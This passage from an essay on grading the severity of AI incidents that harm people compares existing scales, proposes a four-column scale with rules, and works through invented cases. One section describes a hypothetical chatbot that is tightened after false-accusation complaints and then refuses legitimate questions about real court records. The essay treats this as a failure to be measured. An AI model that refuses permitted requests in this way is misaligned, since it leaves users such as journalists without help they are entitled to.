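| People losing jobs | 56% | 25% |

Concern reflects both how bad a harm would be and how likely it seems, so the experts may be less concerned about loneliness only because they think AI is less likely to cause it. If they also think loneliness is less severe, a rubric written by AI specialists will rate isolation and dependence lower than the public would. Their ratings of bias would not differ from the public's in this way, at least on average.

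Patients also have priorities that professionals don't expect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which primary care patients reported psychological harms, including anger, belittlement and lost trust, far more often than physical or economic ones. These counts don't measure severity, and most visits to a doctor cause no physical injury. But a safety team that heard only from doctors would have missed most of what these patients reported.

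Victims know best what happened to them, while staff see many cases and can compare them. But staff also have an interest in low ratings, since a high rating means more work and an awkward report to managers. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues suggest starting with cases that everyone calls severe, which is a sensible way to build support for a new scheme. But if that rule were permanent, the hospital or AI company could veto any complaint against it.

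## How could a scale grade both kinds of harm?

A company that wants to grade a broken wrist and a ruined reputation on one scale has to decide how many ratings each incident gets, how to combine them, and what can raise a rating. Each option has a drawback, and some options change which incident staff deal with first.

### One level or several columns?

A single overall severity level is quick to assign, and the employee deciding whether to wake an engineer needs one answer. But the rater weighs injury against humiliation in their head, so nobody can check how they did it. Rating each kind of harm in a separate column records those judgements, but it takes longer, and the company then needs a rule for combining the ratings.

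The simplest rule gives the incident the level of its worst column and ignores every other harm. A company can instead count the columns at level 3 or above. An older page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* similarly lists incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories, and reports that the number of these incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Counting recognises incidents that hurt people in several ways, but it also ranks an incident higher when several columns happen to describe it. A company could also add up all the columns.

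Singh, in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification*, proposes a compromise. The worst harm sets the base score, and the other harms add half their combined weight, up to a cap, so that many small harms can't add up to a severe one. If the cap is smaller than the gap between two levels, the other harms only break ties between incidents whose worst harms are at the same level, but if it is larger, the result depends on the numbers chosen for the levels.

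### How many people, and which people?

The severity level can rise when an incident affects many people. Gomez and colleagues note that under DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, a failure that affects more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients meets one of the tests for a "major" incident. A percentage threshold lets a large company harm more people before it applies, while a fixed number can be too low for a large company. For example, 1,000 people are only 0.002% of a chatbot's 50 million users, and almost any fault could affect that many.

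A scale can also account for who was harmed. Gomez and colleagues found that their severity scale rated the Grok pictures of children no higher than those of adults, even though nearly 10% of the content recovered by one investigation showed minors in sexual activities. They propose a "vulnerability modifier", which would raise the rating when the victims are children or, for example, people who already have psychosis. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use the results to rate incidents.

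A modifier that raises the severity rating for vulnerable users can count their vulnerability twice. If a chatbot's remark puts a girl with anorexia in hospital, the hospital stay already reflects her vulnerability. The modifier is more useful before anyone knows the effect, when staff would otherwise guess how a typical adult would react. But it also gives a company a reason not to find out which of its users are vulnerable.

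### Harm that cannot be undone

Gomez and colleagues measure irreversibility with a number, D, that runs from 0 (everything can return to how it was) to 1 (nothing can). They estimate it separately for four questions:

1. Can anyone stop the process that is causing harm?
2. Can the company regain control of the system?
3. Can it restore the system's earlier technical state?
4. Can society return to its earlier state?

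Staff rarely know D at triage, so Gomez and colleagues use the worst value consistent with the first report and revise it later. They base this on work by the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that it is worth keeping options open when an action might do permanent damage and better information is coming. Staff can lower a rating that was too high the next day, but if they rate a fake nude too low, hundreds of people may have copied it by then.

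The four questions suit a poisoned AI model better than an injured person, because none of them covers whether one victim can recover. A severity scale for people can account for recovery more simply by building duration into each level, as the NHS does with its six-month limit. A separate weight for permanence would then count duration twice.

### Minimum levels

A company can decide in advance that certain harms never fall below a given level. Gomez and colleagues describe a precedent in public health. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu, however mild. A minimum level for sexualised pictures of real people would cover a victim who never finds out about them, because staff would grade what somebody did to her instead of how she felt.

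Minimum levels are blunt, because a picture that nobody else saw gets the same minimum as one that a whole school saw. Staff will also argue about definitions, such as whether a picture of a politician in swimwear is sexualised, and the list won't cover new kinds of abuse until someone updates it.

### The company's own reputation

DORA, a rule about financial firms' computer failures, includes "reputational impact" among its categories of harm, presumably meaning harm to the firm's own reputation. A company has good reason to track bad press, since it needs to prepare answers and warn its managers. If it records publicity on a separate line, it can use that line to decide who handles the press without raising the severity of a harmless but embarrassing chatbot answer. This adds a form to fill in, and senior managers may still pay more attention to the publicity line.

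### A revised scale

The scale below has four columns and four levels. It covers harm to people, so the company would keep its existing scales for outages, security flaws and purely financial losses. An incident that matches an entry beginning with "any" gets at least that entry's level.

| Level | Body | Mind | Reputation | Dignity and equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Slight | Heals in days without treatment | Distress for a few days at most | A false claim that few people see and a correction can reach | A demeaning remark that only its target sees |
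| 2 Moderate | Needs treatment, or takes up to six months to heal | Treatment or disrupted daily life for up to six months | Damage to work or friendships that mostly recovers; any false claim, seen by others, that a named person committed a serious crime | Slurs or stereotypes shown to others; any lost chance of a job, loan or home because of race, sex or similar |
| 3 Serious | Effects last more than six months, or the person needs life-saving treatment | Treatment or disrupted daily life for more than six months; any encouragement to self-harm | Loss of a job, home or close relationships | Any sexualised picture of a real adult without consent; loss of an existing job or home because of race, sex or similar |
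| 4 Grave | Death or severe permanent disability | Permanent mental illness that ends independent life | Wrongful imprisonment, or lasting exclusion from work or community | Any sexualised picture of a child |

Staff apply five rules.

1. Rate each column for the worst-affected person. Write 0 if there was no harm and "?" if nobody knows.
2. Until the effects are clear, use the worst outcome that the first report supports, and set a date to rate the incident again.
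3. Raise a column by one level if at least 1,000 people suffered harm at that level, or if the victim is a child or someone in crisis and the effects are not yet clear. A column can rise only once, and never from 3 to 4.
4. The incident's level is its highest column. Within a level, incidents that harmed more people come first.
5. Record publicity, legal exposure and damage to the company's reputation separately. They never change the level.

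Rule 4 requires the company to accept that all the harms in a row are roughly equally bad. A fake nude then ranks with an injury that lasts more than six months. Many people would disagree, some because they consider the picture worse. The rows are judgements, which a company could check by asking people which of two harms is worse, as researchers did to produce the disability weights.

### Four incidents

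All four incidents are invented.

- **Wrist.** A delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, which heals in six weeks. She pays $2,000 in medical bills and is nervous for a few days.
- **Accusation.** A chatbot tells 5,000 readers that a named electrician was convicted of assaulting a child, and gives his home address. He has no criminal record. His employer dismisses him, he loses $15,000 in pay before finding another job, and he sees a doctor after sleeping badly for two months.
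- **Pictures.** An image tool makes 20,000 sexualised pictures of 6,000 real adults, most of them women, and users post the pictures publicly. One woman has had a month of therapy. (At their peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 such images an hour, by the figure Gomez and colleagues give, so this is about three hours' output.)
- **Filter.** A hiring filter used across a country marks down one ethnic group among 100,000 applicants. The group has 12,000 applicants, and 3,000 of them miss interviews that a neutral filter would have given them.

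The count of 3,000 people harmed by the filter depends on the baseline. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against what would have happened without AI. If human recruiters would have rejected 2,000 of the same people, the filter made things worse for only 1,000. The example uses a neutral filter as the baseline because the applicants were entitled to equal treatment whether people or software screened them.

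Under CSET's definitions on the AI Incident Database, all four incidents are "moderate". The wrist incident caused an injury but no death. The accusation materially affected the electrician's finances, and the pictures and the filter materially affected people's social interests or civil liberties. A rater who counts victims spread across a country as national disruption would raise the pictures and the filter to "severe".

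The table uses the wording that MIT FutureTech gave its experts for its ten-column scale. It omits four columns in which every incident scores 1. The last row is a version of the robot accident in which the pedestrian dies.

| Incident | Physical | Financial | Content | Differential treatment | Rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accusation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
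| Pictures | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Death | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Several of these ratings are arguable. The accusation gets a 2 for content because it was harmful misinformation that reached thousands of people, and a 2 for privacy because the chatbot gave his address. It gets only a 1 for rights because level 2 starts at restrictions on thousands of people. The pictures get a 3 for content because they are targeted harassment, and a 2 for differential treatment because they mostly show women. Their 3 for privacy depends on counting a fake picture of a real face as a breach of identifiable data.

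For the filter, suppose one in 30 of the missed interviews would have led to a job, and each of those 100 people lost $8,000. The total is $800,000, which is level 2. If the rate were one in 20, the total would be $1.2 million, which is level 3.

**Microsoft's AI classification** gives none of the four cases a severity level. The robot accident is neither a security flaw nor harmful content. The accusation, like the one against the school caretaker, doesn't clearly fit any content category. The pictures fit "Sexual Content" and the filter fits "Fairness". If they came from a finished Microsoft service, both would probably be in scope for investigation but unrated.

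**The revised scale.**

| Incident | Body | Mind | Reputation | Dignity and equal treatment | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Accusation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pictures | 0 | 2 | ? | 3 | 3 |
| Filter | 0 | ? | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Death | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The accusation is graded 3 because the electrician lost his job. The filter starts at 2 because people lost chances at a job, and rises to 3 because it affected more than 1,000 people. The pictures start at 3, and rule 3 stops them from rising to 4. All three incidents end at 3, so they are ranked by the number of people affected, with the pictures first, the filter second and the accusation third. If any of the pictures showed a child, that incident would be graded 4.

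### Changing the rule

The next table ranks the five incidents under each combining rule, without yet using the number of people to break ties. An equals sign marks a tie, and a "?" counts as 0.

| Rule | MIT scale | Revised scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest column | Pictures = filter = death, then accusation = wrist | Death, then pictures = filter = accusation, then wrist |
| Columns at 3 or above | Pictures, filter, death, then accusation = wrist | Death = pictures = filter = accusation, then wrist |
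| Sum of columns | Pictures (17), filter (15), accusation (13), death (12), wrist (11) | Pictures = accusation (5), death (4), filter = wrist (3) |

The wrist injury ranks last or joint last every time, so the choice of rule matters little for it. The death's rank changes the most. It ranks first on the revised scale when ranking is by the highest column, but below the accusation on both scales when the columns are added.

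The adjustments also affect the ranking. If the revised scale ignored the number of people affected, the filter would drop to 2 and tie with the wrist injury. If that number could raise a 3 to a 4, the pictures would tie with the death. Some people would think that is right for 6,000 victims, but a company should make that choice openly, before it has an incident to rate.

### Why the sum is the least defensible rule

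Adding the columns treats the steps between levels as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't support. It also lets several small harms outweigh a death. On the MIT scale, the accusation's three 2s add up to 6, more than the 3 for a death, although nobody intended the levels to be read that way. Both adding the columns and taking the highest score require levels to be comparable across columns, which Mylius does not claim they are, but taking the highest score doesn't require equal steps.

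The sum depends on how finely the scale divides harms. The same pictures add to it three times, through their content, rights and privacy ratings. If a rater decides that a fake picture isn't a privacy breach, the sum falls from 17 to 15 and the pictures tie with the filter. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added a psychological column, which would raise the pictures' sum further above the death's, even though what happened to people hasn't changed. Counting the columns with high ratings has the same weakness, except that harms at level 1 or 2 don't affect the count.

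Missing information also lowers a sum. On the revised scale, the filter gets the same rating as a broken wrist partly because nobody asked the rejected applicants how they were. A company that adds up the column scores can therefore lower its ratings by not asking. Under the highest-column rule, a missing answer changes the rating only if its score would have been the highest.

### Published attempts and trials

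Singh published the scoring method to stop anyone from patenting it. Besides the cap on lesser harms, it includes a multiplier for the number of people affected and an adjustment that can only lower the score when evidence is weak. When confidence is low, a person must review whether the incident meets a legal reporting threshold. The abstract doesn't mention any trial of the method. A physician's post on the forum LessWrong, *Looking for feedback on proposed AI health risk scoring*, suggests scoring seven dimensions, including physical safety, mental health and "AI Bonding". The physician, who had tried and failed to report a fault in an AI product's filter, calls the score "purely heuristic and not battle-hardened".

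In trials of narrower scales, the results depended heavily on what raters had to judge. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents by the actions they take, such as sending data outside the company. Three AI models rated records of those actions and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91. But all three rated the worst cases, level 6 chains of actions, as a 4 every time, because they identified the worst single action and missed the step that made it worse. They also rated too high more often than too low.

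In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. They agreed on the severity of potential harm about as often as chance would predict (alpha was about zero). Another measure suggested that only about 19% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses. Much of the disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical approaches, so more careful reading alone would not have resolved it.

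The two trials aren't directly comparable, since one used AI models and the other used people. Their results still favour wording based on observable facts, such as "treatment for up to six months", over wording about how harmful something might be. But someone has to follow up with the victim to learn those facts. Neither trial tested a scale that grades injury and distress together.

### How the revised scale could fail

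**Ratings can inflate.** Worst-case ratings and minimum levels both raise scores, and a team that wants engineers' attention has a reason to rate incidents higher. If ratings inflated, the share of incidents at levels 3 and 4 would grow, the typical level 3 case would become milder, with fewer people harmed or shorter recoveries, and engineers would take longer to respond to level 3 incidents. CSET's annotators rated 46 of their 100 incidents "negligible" and six "severe", though a company's complaints will be a different mix. To tell inflation from worse incidents, the company can have staff rate the same 30 old cases every six months, with the original levels hidden. A rise in those ratings would mean that staff are applying the scale less strictly than before.

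Raters disagree, so an incident's level would depend on who was on duty, and later reviews would change many ratings, some up and some down. Clear definitions don't entirely prevent this disagreement. CSET's definitions put every death at "severe" or "critical", yet the AI Incident Database lists eight incidents with deaths and at most seven at those levels.

**The scale could lead a company to block lawful speech.** If any false accusation of a serious crime rates at least a 2, the easiest way to avoid one is to stop the chatbot from discussing crime in connection with named people. It would then refuse a journalist's question about a minister's real fraud conviction. Complaints about false accusations would fall, which would look like success, but refusals of harmless questions would rise. To detect this, the company could run a fixed set of legitimate requests before and after each change,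 including questions about public court records and scenes from novels, and count the refusals. It could also treat wrongful refusals as incidents and grade them on a separate scale.

**Staff game the thresholds.** A manager who wants to avoid a postmortem can estimate 950 victims instead of 1,050, or split one incident into two. The data would then show many incidents just under 1,000 victims and few just above. If 24 incidents in a year have between 900 and 999 victims and only five have between 1,000 and 1,099, chance is an unlikely explanation, and someone outside the team should recount a sample. Other signs are recoveries that end just before six months and a growing number of question marks in the mind column. Publicity may also affect ratings despite rule 5. If it does, incidents with press coverage will get higher levels than similar ones without it.

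### A test with two raters

A company could test the scale on its own past complaints before relying on it. It could first ask a few people to think aloud while they use the scale, as Saeri and colleagues did with six experts who completed the survey. This is an easy way to find wording that people misread.

1. Draw 150 complaints at random, 50 mainly about injury, 50 about distress and 50 about reputation or dignity. A company with few injuries could borrow cases from public databases.
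2. Remove the original ratings and any mention of press coverage.
3. Have two people rate every column separately, from the same files, without talking to each other.
4. Calculate their agreement for each column before they discuss anything, as Jiao and colleagues did for categories of harm.
5. Let the raters discuss their differences, and note whether each came from the wording, missing facts or values.

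The most useful result is the difference between columns. If the raters agree about distress nearly as often as about injuries, disagreement is a poor reason to leave distress off the scale. The company should report the full table of ratings as well as a summary statistic, because the statistic can mislead when almost every rating is a 1. Small samples limit the test. If the raters agree on about 70% of cases, a gap between two groups of 50 cases must be at least about 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

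To test for bias, the raters could also see ten of the complaints twice, some weeks apart, once with an invented headline attached. If they assign a higher level when the headline is there, the separate line for publicity isn't working. Six months later, the company could contact the people who complained and ask how they are. Raters can agree and still be wrong, and only this follow-up would show whether the people they rated as slightly harmed had recovered within days.
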